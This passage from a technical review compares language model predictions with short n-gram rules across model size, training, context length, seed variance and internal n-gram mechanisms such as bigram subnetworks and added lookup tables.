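The Pythia models let researchers separate the effects of size and training, because at any given step the models differ in size but not in training data. At the end of training, the larger models' predictions are further from those of short n-grams, so size has an effect even when the amount of training text is equal. Comparing checkpoints of one model shows that training also has an effect when size is fixed.

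It is unclear whether model size and training have separate effects. Larger Pythia models generally enter each phase earlier in training, so size may only speed up the same progression. If so, a small model with more training would eventually look like a large one. Nguyen's TinyStories results fit this idea, because three extra passes through the data took the smallest model further from short rules than a ninefold increase in size did.

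The small Pythia models suggest that there is a limit to this. Their weights settle with more emphasis on word frequency and less on 5-grams than those of the large models. A shortage of text can't be the reason, because by the end of training the 14-million-parameter model has seen more than 20,000 tokens per parameter, compared with 25 for the largest model. Training the small models longer on the same kind of text would probably not remove the difference. The large models' weights might still be changing, so the difference between fully trained models could be larger than the one at the end of Pythia's training.

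The timing of the phases is also less regular than it appears from the Pythia models alone. The larger of the two Open-GPT2 models enters the phases later. The models trained on OpenWebText generally reach each phase in fewer steps than Pythia, even though they see only a quarter as many tokens per step. Neither parameter count nor token count is enough to predict when a model will reach a given phase. Other training settings, such as the learning rate, may matter as much.

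A more informative comparison would match models by loss. A large model early in training and a small one later on can predict new text equally well. If they are also equally close to bigrams, size affects the resemblance only by improving prediction. If the large model is further from bigrams, it must reach the same loss in a different way. Michaelov and colleagues don't report this comparison, but most of the data for it exists, because they measured how well all their models predict seven standard collections of text. The comparison would cover only part of the range of losses, since the smallest models never reach the loss of the largest.

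### A comparison with human readers

Human reading times provide independent evidence about these changes. People read predictable words faster, so researchers can use a model's probabilities to predict how long a reader looks at each word. Earlier studies found that beyond a certain point, better language models predict reading times less well. To explain this, Michaelov and Levy propose that reading times mostly reflect short n-grams, which the better models' predictions follow less closely.

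One study measured how well each model checkpoint's predictions correlate with n-gram predictions and with reading times. The reading times came from two sets of eye-tracking data, one from people reading short passages and one from 14 people reading a novel. The models came from the Pythia, Open-GPT2 and Gemstone families, and the Gemstone family included 22 models with 50 million to 2 billion parameters. The most n-gram-like checkpoints were the best at predicting reading times. For the Pythia models on the short passages, the two sets of correlations had a correlation of 0.993 with each other, using bigrams and the time from first looking at a word to first looking away.

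Such a high figure needs some caution, because successive checkpoints of one model are similar and any two curves that rise and then fall tend to correlate. But the figure also depends on when the curves peak. On the novel, the same calculation for Pythia gives 0.967 with bigrams and only 0.377 with word frequency, although the correlation with word frequency also rises and falls during training. N-gram counts give similar evidence without any neural network, since unigrams and bigrams correlate with reading times better than longer n-grams do.

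Models that have moved away from short n-grams predict reading speed less accurately, but they better predict how people would continue a sentence. On the sentence beginnings that Jacobs and Grobol used, the match with the words people supplied generally improves with model size. Someone asked to finish a sentence has time to use all of it, whereas a reader's eyes spend less than a quarter of a second on most words.

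## Why short rules miss some predictions

A short n-gram rule can't match a model that uses text from outside the rule's context. The smallest possible error can be calculated from the model's predictions alone. The match is also worse when training runs disagree or when a pattern occurs only in the prompt. Larger models disagree less from run to run, but they may use more distant text, so one source of error may shrink while another grows.

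### The smallest possible error

Take two versions of the story about Lily. Her mother refuses the dog in one and the cat in the other, and both continue "so Lily got a". Call the model's two predictions p₁ and p₂. A rule with four tokens of context gives the same prediction q in both versions, because the last four tokens are the same. Variational distance obeys the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through q can't be shorter than the direct route from p₁ to p₂:

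d(p₁, q) + d(q, p₂) ≥ d(p₁, p₂) = D.

The rule's two errors add up to at least D, so they average at least D/2. Suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 after the mother refuses the dog and 0.2 after she refuses the cat, with the rest going to "dog" each time. Then D = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the rule's average error is at least 0.3. A rule that gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 is off by 0.3 in both versions, while a rule that gives it 0.8 matches the model in the first version and is off by 0.6 in the second.

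This limit applies to any predictor that uses only the last four tokens, such as a smoothed n-gram model or a small neural network. It also holds for L-infinity and Jensen-Shannon distance, but not for KL divergence, which doesn't obey the triangle inequality. For a larger group of contexts with the same ending, a rule's average error is at least half the average distance between pairs of the model's predictions.

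Choosing a rule after seeing the model's prediction loosens the limit, because the two versions can then use different rules. If the chosen rules give predictions q₁ and q₂, the detour has three parts, and the average error is at least

(D − d(q₁, q₂)) / 2.

Suppose the rule for "so Lily got a" gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and the rule for "got a" gives it 0.35. When the mother refuses the dog, the model gives "cat" 0.8, so the first rule is closer, with an error of 0.3. When she refuses the cat, the model gives it 0.2, so the second rule is closer, with an error of 0.15. Using the closer rule each time gives an average error of 0.225, compared with 0.3 for either rule alone. If the two rules' probabilities were at least 0.6 apart, the formula would allow an error of zero in both versions.

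The limit applies again when there are more versions of the story than rules. The suffix ruleset offers the same eight predictions whatever came before the last seven tokens. Suppose 100 different openings lead the model to 100 predictions, each at least D from all the others. Each rule can be closer than D/2 to at most one of them, so at least 92 of the openings have an error of D/2 or more. The full ruleset, with up to 610 rules, could in principle cover all 100, but only if its rules happened to give the right predictions.

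A larger model could raise or lower the limit. If it uses the mother's refusal more fully and gives "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, D rises to 0.8 and the limit for a single rule rises to 0.4. But a small model's predictions might depend on earlier words that have no bearing on what comes next. Removing that dependence in a better model would make its predictions for contexts with the same ending more alike and lower the limit. The rise in distance from one-token rules in Nguyen's comparison of three sizes suggests that the first effect is stronger for very short contexts, although sharper predictions alone can also increase D.

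### How much context predictions need

In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the preceding text a model needs to predict a token. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and sampled positions where the model, given the full text, confidently predicted the actual next token. They then gave the model only the last 32 tokens and lengthened the context until the model ranked the correct token first, with a probability at least 0.2 higher than that of the second-ranked token. For sequences of 1,000 to 7,000 tokens, 75–80% of these predictions needed at most the last 96 tokens.

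Vakilian and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why n-gram rules match models as often as they do. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because the shortest context they tried was 32 tokens, more than four times as long as Nguyen's longest rule. That usually includes the previous sentence, so a prediction that depends on the mother's refusal would count as short-context, but a seven-token rule would miss it. The sample also leaves out every position where the model was wrong or unsure.

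Matching the model's whole distribution takes more context than getting the right token. Vakilian and colleagues also looked for the shortest context that brings the prediction within a Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.2 of the full-context prediction, which guarantees a variational distance of at most 0.28. Most positions still needed only a small part of the text, but the skew toward short contexts was weaker. With a stricter threshold of 0.1, many positions needed either a small part of the text or nearly all of it, especially in the shorter documents. An average distance can hide this kind of split, in which short rules do well at many positions and cannot do well at others.

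Distant text still improves predictions slightly. *Large language models and the entropy of English* reports that average loss on web text keeps falling as the context grows to about 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 tokens. At some positions, the model becomes almost certain of the next token only when it has a long context. These positions account for about half of the fall in average entropy, and the rest comes from a gradual decline elsewhere. When a model is certain of the next token, a short rule that spreads its probability over ten words will be far from the model's prediction.

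*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) offers a reason for this slow decline. It attributes most of the benefit of very long contexts to reduced uncertainty about the text's "effective grammar", the particular set of regularities that produced it. A word 2,000 tokens back might matter only because it helps identify the text as a court opinion or a children's story. If so, separate n-gram tables for each kind of text would recover part of what a single table misses. They would help much less if the next word depended on one particular distant word, as it does in the story about Lily.

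#### What is known about model size

The evidence on whether larger models need more context is limited. Vakilian and colleagues found the same bias toward short contexts in Llama models of three sizes, the smallest with 1 billion parameters. But their method tests each model on the tokens it predicts correctly. A larger model predicts more of the difficult tokens correctly, so it is tested on a different set. Size could therefore still affect how much context a given token needs, even though the overall results are similar.

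In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters have almost the same loss beyond 1,000 characters of context. But the models come from different developers, and Meta trained its 1-billion-parameter model partly on the outputs of models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Training matters, since in a 1.7-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained, loss with short contexts soon came close to its final value, while loss with long contexts improved much more slowly.

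A longer context window doesn't guarantee better use of context either. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) varied the length of training sequences and found that language modelling got worse beyond 8,000 tokens at every model size tested. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) gives a possible explanation. It splits the loss into the loss of an ideal predictor, which falls as the context grows, and the gap between that predictor and the trained model, which rises because longer contexts are harder to learn from. Both results concern contexts far longer than any n-gram rule, so larger models' predictions could still differ a lot from those of seven-token rules.

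A better test would run every Pythia model on the same held-out tokens and measure the distance between each model's prediction from the full text and its prediction from only the last seven tokens. This would need no corpus lookups, so it would also work for models whose training text isn't public. If the distance grew with model size even after a correction for sharper predictions, larger models would be using more of the text before those seven tokens.

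### How usable context grows with training data

Theory is clearer about the effect of training data than about the effect of parameters. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) calculates how quickly a model's loss should fall as its training text grows, using two measurable properties of the text.

One property is how much extra context helps. Let Hₙ be the lowest possible average loss for a predictor that uses the previous n tokens, and H∞ the loss that remains with unlimited context. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that the difference shrinks as a power of n:

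Hₙ − H∞ ∝ n^(−γ).

A larger γ means that the benefit of additional context runs out sooner.

The other property is how strongly tokens n places apart are related. A table lists, for each pair of tokens, how often the second occurs n places after the first, minus the frequency expected by chance. The table's largest singular value measures the strength of its strongest pattern. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that this value falls as n^(−β).

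A model can learn to use a distant token only if the relationship stands out from chance fluctuations in the training text. With P tokens of text, those fluctuations have a size of about P^(−1/2). The relationship at distance n is therefore detectable as long as n^(−β) is greater than about P^(−1/2), so the longest usable context is

n*(P) ∝ P^(1/(2β)).

Putting this length into the first formula gives the loss:

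loss − H∞ ∝ P^(−γ/(2β)).

The last step also assumes that once the model can use a distant token, it learns to use it well fairly quickly, so that most of the remaining loss comes from text still too far back for it to use.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ, from the benefit of extra context | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β, from the relation between distant tokens | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
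| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Usable context with ten times the data | 3.7 times as long | 3.4 times as long |
| Reducible loss with ten times the data | 35% lower | 28% lower |

Cagnetta and colleagues tested these predictions on TinyStories and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each, and the loss fell at about the predicted rate on both. The test is fairly demanding because they didn't fit either exponent to the curve of loss against amount of training data. But they did estimate γ from how a trained model's loss varies with context length, because counting long contexts directly would take far too much text.

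In a second test, Cagnetta and colleagues looked at each context length separately. If longer contexts only need more data before they become useful, the curves of loss against data should have the same shape for every length. When the researchers divided the amount of data by n^(2β) and multiplied the loss by n^γ, the curves roughly coincided. For one type of transformer on TinyStories, however, a β between 0.6 and 0.7 seemed to line the curves up better than the measured 0.88.

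They also checked the fast-learning assumption on TinyStories. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, the loss approached its limit faster than the overall loss fell. They expect n-gram models to violate this assumption because the number of possible contexts grows quickly with length.

That difference suggests more training data should widen the gap between transformers and count-based rules. If text has an average uncertainty of h nats per token, there are roughly e^(hn) typical sequences of n tokens. The longest context that counts can cover well therefore grows only with the logarithm of the corpus size. At 2.26 nats, the loss of Nguyen's largest Wikipedia model, ten times as much text adds about one token to that context. In the theory, the same increase makes the transformer's usable context more than three times as long.

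Cagnetta and colleagues studied models large enough that training data was the only constraint. Their theory implies that two such models trained on the same text should have the same usable context, whatever their size. It therefore can't explain why Pythia models of different sizes, trained on about the same amount of text, differ in how closely they follow short n-grams.

The tests also covered a limited range. With the largest datasets, the usable context was only a few tens of tokens, and Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the theory holds for trillions of training tokens and context windows of 100,000 tokens. On WikiText, the relation between tokens weakens with distance in two stages, and they measured β only on the first, up to about 32 tokens. If the theory holds at the larger scale, larger models will depart from short rules partly because they have seen more text, since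 developers usually add training data when they add parameters.

### Disagreement between training runs

Separately trained copies of a model don't give identical predictions, so a single rule can't match all of them. The same inequality applies, with two training runs in place of two contexts. If two runs' predictions for the same context are a distance V apart, any single rule has an average error of at least V/2. This bound also holds for more than two runs if V is the model variance, which is the average distance between pairs of predictions. For example, if the model variance is 0.4, the average error is at least 0.2.

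This limit applies to backoff and to any other rule chosen without using the model's output. It doesn't strictly apply to Nguyen's size comparison, where each network has its own optimal rule. A flexible ruleset can partly fit the quirks of a single run, so some of the agreement in that comparison may come from matching noise that another run wouldn't reproduce.

High variance across runs guarantees a poor match, but a match can also be poor when variance is low, because all the runs could agree on a prediction that no n-gram rule gives. Nguyen tested how often this happens with five copies of the 160-million-parameter model, which differed only in the order of their training data. The test used about 6,000 seven-token contexts from the TinyStories training set, ranging from very common to unique. For each context, Nguyen looked for the suffix rule with the smallest average distance from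 the five predictions.

Contexts with low model variance tended to have a rule close to the model's prediction, even when they were rare. Nguyen calls this the approximation criterion. Frequency was a weaker predictor of a close match. The model's predictions for common contexts were generally close to the full seven-token counts, but for rare contexts the match varied widely. Among contexts that occurred only once, some predictions were close to the counts and others had almost nothing in common with them.

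Many of the low-variance predictions that were far from the seven-token counts were close to a rule with a shorter context. Nguyen interprets this as the models backing off to shorter contexts. About 6,800 six-token contexts from Wikipedia gave nearly the same results.

The distance can never be less than half the variance, so arithmetic guarantees part of the relation between them. The informative finding is that few contexts have low variance but no close rule, though even that could have a simple cause. Where one continuation is almost certain, the runs will agree, and any rule that predicts it will be close. Comparing contexts with similar entropy would show whether variance adds anything beyond this, but Nguyen doesn't report that comparison.

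The models in this test also received only the six or seven tokens that the rules could use, so the test removes the effect of distant text. Its result may not hold for ordinary documents, where five runs could all use the same earlier sentence and agree on a prediction that no short rule gives.

Nguyen found that a transformer trained with only one token of context came much closer to the bigram counts than one trained on longer contexts, as is usual, when both predicted from a single token. Ordinary training therefore makes the bigram counts harder to learn. Both models did worse on rare tokens, so rare contexts are difficult even for a network that only has to learn bigrams.

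#### What happens as models grow

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares Pythia models trained from different random seeds, the numbers that set the starting parameters and the order of the data. It uses five runs at each size from 14 million to 410 million parameters and measures the KL divergence between runs on 4,662 tokens. Runs of the larger models became more alike later in training, while runs of the smallest model ended about as far apart as they had started.

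Runs agreed best on common tokens, on function words such as "the", and on tokens that were easy to predict. For "ptions", the end of a split word, the average divergence was 0.013, so the variational distance between two runs averaged at most about 0.08. Runs differed much more on nouns and rare tokens, and on rare tokens they were further apart at the end of training than at the beginning.

The advantage of larger models may be greater than these results suggest. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) left out seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model because both had sudden rises in training loss. Fehlauer and colleagues included seed 3, which is in four of their ten pairs of runs at that size and may make the model look less stable than it is.

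Kishino and colleagues also found that the divergence between the remaining runs at 410 million parameters was about 0.1 bits per byte of text. Between models of different sizes, from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, it was 0.15 to 1.7 bits per byte. The differences between sizes are therefore more than run-to-run variation, at least in the probabilities that models give to whole passages.

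The lower variance of larger models allows a fixed rule to match them more closely, but doesn't guarantee that it will. If model variance fell from 0.4 to 0.2, the smallest possible average error would fall from 0.2 to 0.1, but a rule's actual error could stay at 0.6. Variance can never force the average error above 0.5, and Nguyen's one-token rules differ from the Wikipedia models by more than 0.7, so something else must account for much of their error.

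The timing of these changes in the Pythia models is a reason not to extend Nguyen's criterion to ordinary text. Training runs start to become more alike around step 2,000, about when the models begin to benefit from patterns in the earlier text. By then, their resemblance to bigrams and trigrams has passed its peak. From that point on, runs of the larger models agree more with each other while moving further from short n-grams. Low variance between runs therefore doesn't imply a close match to a short rule, though it may still go with a close match to a longer one.

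### Patterns that exist only in the prompt

A model can also use regularities that occur in the prompt but not in its training text. This is a form of in-context learning, in which the context improves a model's predictions without changing its parameters. Nguyen leaves it out of the study because rules based on training counts can't capture it.

Copying is the simplest case. Suppose a new story introduces a dragon called Zibbomax and later continues "the dragon's name was". A model can find the earlier mention and copy the name token by token. If the name never occurs in the training data, no n-gram count includes it in full. If another story called the dragon Quorvel, the model's predictions for the two stories would have almost no overlap. D is then close to 1, and any single rule whose context doesn't include the name has an average error of nearly 0.5.

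Giving a rule a longer context doesn't let it copy a new name from earlier in the prompt. A long enough context includes the earlier mention, but a rule that keeps the new name has no matches in the training data. A rule that replaces the name with wildcards has matches, but it predicts names from other stories. Copying can matter even within seven tokens, for example in a list that repeats an unusual phrase. None of Nguyen's rules can compare two parts of the prompt, which copying requires.

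The evidence is mixed on whether copying increases with model size. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 20 models from four families and measured how much a statement in the prompt raises the probability that the model repeats it. This effect generally weakened as models got larger, but it increased slightly for false statements.

The effect may be weaker in larger models because they already give true statements a high probability, so the prompt has less to add. This would also explain why false statements don't follow the trend. If so, the weaker effect would reflect better knowledge of facts rather than less ability to copy, and the result wouldn't apply to invented details such as a dragon's name.

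The same study found that a statement in the prompt also raises the probability of a different statement on a similar topic, and that this effect is stronger in larger models. It attributes this to larger models being better at picking up the topic or style of the prompt. That would make their predictions differ more from those of short rules even when they copy nothing from the prompt, because a rule's counts come from texts on every topic.

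One could measure the role of copying by adding rules that find where the last few tokens appeared earlier in the same prompt and count which tokens followed them. If a prompt ended with "the dragon's name was" and had used that phrase before, such a rule would predict the start of the right name. If these rules reduced the error more for large models than for small ones, copying would explain part of why predictions move further from training counts as models grow. An equal reduction at all sizes would mean the cause was something less literal than copying, such as topic or meaning.

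## N-gram lookup inside language models

A large model's predictions could move away from bigrams because the network has lost the parts that compute bigram predictions, or because it still has them but corrects their results with other information. Comparing outputs can't show which explanation is right, so researchers have looked inside trained networks, and some have built n-gram tables into new ones. Their results support the second explanation, although the evidence is weaker than it first looks.

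### Neurons that respond to particular n-grams

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for each position in a text, and every layer adds to those numbers. One part of each layer, the feed-forward block, contains thousands of neurons. Each active neuron adds its own fixed list of numbers to the hidden state, multiplied by how strongly the neuron is active.

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that respond to specific tokens in OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. An inactive neuron in OPT has a value of exactly zero, which made it easy to record which neurons were active at each position in over 5 million tokens of text. They counted a neuron as a token detector if five or fewer tokens accounted for 95% of its activations, and if the tokens that activated it at least 95%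 of the time they occurred also accounted for 95% of its activations.

One token detector in the largest model responds to "weather" in its various spellings. It raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions" as next tokens and lowers the score of "weather" itself. This effect is much like a row of a bigram table. Over 80% of the token detectors lower the score of the token that activates them.

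The 66-billion-parameter OPT model has 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2% of its roughly 2.4 million feed-forward neurons. Larger models generally have more detectors, and the number of three-token sequences with a detector jumps at 30 billion parameters. Detectors may not make up a larger share of neurons in larger models, though, because the 66-billion-parameter model has 64 times as many neurons as the smallest. Voita and colleagues also found that active neurons in the first half of the network become more specialised as models grow, responding to fewer different n-grams.

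Unlike the others, the 350-million-parameter model has no such specialised neurons. It also rescales its hidden states at a different point in each layer than the other models do, so the number of n-gram neurons depends on design details as well as size. The study recorded activations but removed no neurons, so it can't show how much the predictions depend on the n-gram neurons.

### Bigram subnetworks

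Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched Pythia and GPT-2 models for a small set of parameters that produces bigram predictions on its own. They froze the trained model and gave each parameter a mask value between 0 and 1 that multiplies it. They then trained only the masks, to minimise

cross-entropy(bigram prediction, masked model's prediction) + λ × average mask value.

The first term rewards a match with the bigram model, and the second penalises every parameter that stays on. During the search, the mask values move towards 0 or 1 until each parameter is either in the subnetwork or out. The embeddings, which translate tokens into the network's internal numbers and back, are kept throughout.

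In every model, the subnetwork's match to the bigram model stopped improving at about 10 million parameters, and much smaller subnetworks did nearly as well. For later tests, Chang and Bergen used subnetworks with 7.2 million parameters in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model (8.5% of its parameters outside the embeddings) and 1.4 million in the 1-billion-parameter one (0.17%). Both subnetworks' token-level losses have a correlation of more than 0.95 with those of the bigram model.

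The next table gives the correlation with bigram losses for the full models and for the best subnetwork in each. The last column shows a control in which Chang and Bergen kept the trained embeddings but replaced the other parameters with random numbers before searching for a subnetwork. They report it for only two of these sizes.

| Pythia model | Full model | Best subnetwork | Best subnetwork with random layers |
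|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.737 | 0.961 | – |
| 160M | 0.690 | 0.964 | 0.965 |
| 410M | 0.650 | 0.983 | – |
| 1B | 0.632 | 0.987 | 0.986 |

As the models grow, their full predictions look less like bigrams, while the best subnetwork looks more like them. In the control, random layers yield a bigram subnetwork as good as the one from trained layers at both sizes, and it improves with size by the same amount. The improvement may therefore come from better embeddings or from having more parameters to choose from, and it doesn't show that training put more bigram computation into the larger model's layers.

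The embeddings alone don't explain the match. With every layer switched off, the correlation is only 0.305 for the model with 160 million parameters and 0.628 for the one with 1 billion. The search needs some layer parameters to connect the two sets of embeddings, but it can find suitable ones even among random numbers.

Removing the bigram subnetwork from a trained model provides stronger evidence. When Chang and Bergen switched off only this subnetwork, the loss rose drastically and the model repeated a single frequent token. Switching off the same number of random parameters, spread across the same parts of the network, had almost no effect. The bigram subnetwork also shares many parameters with a second subnetwork, which Chang and Bergen trained to reproduce the full model's predictions with as few parameters as possible. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the second subnetwork has 0.93%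 of the model's parameters but includes 38% of the bigram subnetwork's.

These parameters matter a great deal in the trained model, but they may do more than predict bigrams. If that were all they did, the model should still be able to use longer contexts after they are removed. The collapse suggests that other parts of the network depend on their output. Most of these parameters are in feed-forward blocks, with the largest group in the first layer, where the hidden state shifts from representing the current token towards representing the next one. Later layers probably can't work without that step. Chang and Bergen don't claim that the full model makes a hidden bigram prediction and then revises it.

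In the 1-billion-parameter model, the best subnetwork match to bigram predictions comes more than 2,000 training steps after the full model's predictions are most bigram-like. The model therefore retains bigram information after its output starts to move away from bigram predictions, though the information becomes less compact. The correlation between a 500,000-parameter subnetwork's predictions and bigram predictions is about 0.949 at step 4,000 and 0.919 at the end of training.

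### Adding a table to the network

Some developers now give the network an explicit n-gram table, so that it doesn't have to build one out of neurons. Each row holds a list of numbers that the network learns in training, and the last few tokens determine which row the network reads. The hidden state does not affect this choice, as *FactorEngram* (2026) notes in its general definition of these tables.

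The possible n-grams far outnumber the table's rows, so a formula called a hash assigns each n-gram to a row. A simple hash joins the n-gram's token numbers into one large number, divides it by the number of rows, and uses the remainder as the row number. Suppose the vocabulary has 100 tokens and the table has 997 rows. The pair 23, 57 becomes 2357, which leaves a remainder of 363, so the network reads row 363. The pair 13, 60 becomes 1360, which leaves the same remainder, so it shares that row. To limit the damage from such collisions, designers use several tables with different hashes, because two n-grams that collide in one table will rarely collide in all of them.

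Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe one such design, called Engram, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and Peking University. After "the tired dog", it looks up "tired dog" and "the tired dog" with eight hashes each and joins the results into one list, e. From e the network computes a key k and a value v. It then compares the key with the hidden state h to get a gate α between 0 and 1:

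α = σ(h · k / √d), new h = h + αv.

In this formula, h and k are rescaled to a standard size, d is the length of each list, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula leaves out a short smoothing step over neighbouring positions. If the entry doesn't suit the context, perhaps because of a collision or a word with two meanings, the gate can close so that the entry has little effect.

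Nguyen's rules return a next-token distribution, whereas the table adds a contribution to the hidden state that the remaining layers can use, change or override.

### How much of a network a table replaces

Most of the tests use mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The network likewise reads only a few rows of a table at a time, so developers can add parameters as either experts or table rows without much change in the computation per token.

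Cheng and colleagues varied the share of inactive parameters in the lookup table while keeping the total parameter count fixed. Loss was lowest at a share of about 20–25% for models of both 5.7 and 9.9 billion parameters. In the larger model, loss fell from 1.725 nats without a table to 1.711 at the best share. Moving too many parameters to the table made the model worse, as one would expect if lookup can replace part of the network's computation but not most of it.

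They then trained two models with 26.7 billion parameters each, one of which had 5.7 billion of its parameters in a table. The table raised the score on MMLU, a test of general and academic knowledge, by 3.0 points, and the score on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, by 5.0. The larger gain on reasoning is surprising for a lookup table. Cheng and colleagues suggest that an ordinary network uses its first layers to assemble familiar phrases, such as "Diana, Princess of Wales", which takes about six layers to recognise, and that a table frees those layers for other work. They support this by showing that hidden states at layer 5 of the model with a table were most similar to those at about layer 12 of the model without one. But they measured this at the last token of names, where a phrase table should help most, so the result doesn't show that the table replaces seven layers of work on ordinary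 text.

With the n-gram lookup table switched off, the trained model did much worse on factual questions but kept most of its reading comprehension ability. This makes sense because the answer to a comprehension question is in the prompt.

#### Does a table help larger networks more?

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models*, a report from the Chinese company Meituan, compared tables with additional experts at several model sizes. With 280 million active parameters, the model with a table was consistently worse than its expert-only counterpart once total parameters exceeded 30 times the active parameters, or about 8.4 billion. With 1.3 billion active parameters, the model with a table was still clearly better at 50 times the active parameters, or about 65 billion in total. They recommend putting at most half of all parameters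 in the table.

The models in that comparison had the same number of layers and differed only in width. Depth had the opposite effect, and when the table held half of the parameters, its advantage shrank markedly in models with more than 20 layers. The results also depend on how much the model would gain from more experts instead. Each additional expert helps less than the one before, so a table can become the better use of parameters in a large model even if the model's need for lookup hasn't changed.

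In *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?*, Kocur (2026) asked instead how much larger a plain network would have to be to match one with a table. The table, a design called Chorus, added about as many parameters as the network already had.

| Size of the network without its table | 16M | 47M | 107M | 204M | 349M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of a plain network with the same loss, relative to it | ×1.34 | ×1.29 | ×1.20 | ×1.18 | ×1.16 |
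| Network parameters replaced per added parameter | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

A table parameter is a poor substitute for a network parameter, and a worse one as the network grows. Even with enough table rows to bring its total to 1.07 billion parameters, a 47-million-parameter network had a higher loss than a plain network with 107 million. Roughly a third of the measured benefit comes from the module's gates and single-token table, not from n-grams.

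This is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and its results need confirmation. All the models were trained on Polish text printed before 1918, none had more than 550 million parameters outside the added tables, and many configurations had only one training run. Multipliers can vary by a few hundredths between runs, so the fall from 1.34 to 1.16 is probably real, but the differences among the three largest sizes may not be. The larger networks were also trained on far less text per parameter. Kocur partly checked for this by comparing networks of 47 and 107 million parameters trained on about the same amount of text per parameter, and the larger one still gained less.

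He tuned the learning rate separately for networks with and without a table, which many such comparisons do not do. At 47 million parameters, this cut the table's benefit by about a third. Comparisons that use one training recipe for both may therefore overstate what a table adds.

The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to. Kocur's larger networks were wider and also deeper, with 24 layers instead of 8, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that a table helps less in deeper networks. Kocur also compared the table with a larger network, which uses more computation per token, while Liu, Zhang and colleagues compared it with adding experts at about the same computation per token. Neither result gives a general rule for how the value of lookup changes with model size.

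*Think Twice* (2026), a report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes two networks that learned to keep the gates on their n-gram tables nearly closed, so removing the tables barely hurt performance. The networks' first layers already combined each token with up to three before it, which made the tables largely redundant. A network can therefore process n-grams even when it barely uses its table.

### Real counts as an input

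The rows in these tables are learned, so they needn't resemble n-gram statistics. *THE COUNT* (Magnusson, Smith and Koh, 2026) uses actual counts instead, which makes it the closest experiment to a comparison between models and n-gram rules. For sequences of up to six tokens, its table stores the most frequent next tokens in the training corpus, scored by Stupid Backoff. The network already has a vector for each token it can predict. *THE COUNT* adds up the vectors for the stored tokens, weighted by their scores, and feeds the result into the first layer alongside the current token.

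The tested networks had 60 million to 1 billion parameters. A standard transformer would have needed 46–89% more computation to match their loss. The results don't isolate the effect of network size, because the networks with 370 million parameters or more used a 797-gigabyte table, while the smaller ones used a 17-gigabyte table.

Magnusson and colleagues also tried mixing the count-based prediction with the network's own prediction at the output, much as in the infini-gram experiments. This helped less than supplying the counts as an input, which suggests that the network processes the counts further. If it mostly reproduced them and only occasionally corrected them, mixing at the output should capture most of the benefit.

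An n-gram table inside a model can be useful without making the model's output predictable by lookup. For the two stories about Lily that continue "so Lily got a", a table that uses the last three tokens returns the same row. Any difference between the model's two predictions comes from how the rest of the network uses the earlier text, so there is still a limit to how closely a single short rule can match both predictions.

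A table could move predictions further from short n-grams. Cheng and colleagues took two models with the same loss, one with a table and one without, and trained both further on long texts. The model with a table then scored 97.0 on a test of retrieving several pieces of information from a long text, against 84.2 for the other. The researchers attribute this to attention having to process less local context. If the same happens on ordinary text, adding a table would make a model use more distant context and match short n-gram rules less well. This could be tested by measuring how far predictions are from n-gram rules in models with and without a table, at equal loss. Magnusson and colleagues have released the counts and trained models needed for this test.

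## Whether larger models are easier or harder to interpret

An explanation of a model can be short and rough or long and accurate, so a claim that larger models are easier to interpret has to specify the explanation's length and accuracy. On Wikipedia, Nguyen's largest model is harder than the smallest to approximate roughly, but slightly easier to approximate closely. Few studies of what happens inside networks compare models of different sizes, and most that do find larger models harder to explain.

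### Fidelity against complexity

Let D(c) be the average distance between a model's predictions and the closest explanations of complexity c or less. D never rises with c, because every simpler explanation remains available. Plotting D against c gives one curve per model. An auditor with time to check only a few rules would compare the models' distances at a fixed complexity, while one who has to meet a standard of accuracy would compare how complex the explanations must be to reach a target distance.

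For Nguyen's full ruleset, complexity can be the maximum number of tokens of context. He gives distances only for whole numbers of tokens, so the values in between need linear interpolation. If the target d lies between the distances at m and m + 1 tokens, the context needed is

c = m + (D(m) − d) / (D(m) − D(m + 1)).

The 160-million-parameter Wikipedia model has a variational distance of 0.527 from the three-token rules and 0.477 from the four-token rules. By linear interpolation, a distance of 0.50 corresponds to 3 + 0.027/0.050 = 3.54 tokens. Using the four-token rules at a random 54% of positions and the three-token rules at the rest would give an expected average distance of 0.50.

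| Target distance | Tokens needed, 160M | 420M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.50 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| 0.45 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 0.40 | 6.9 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

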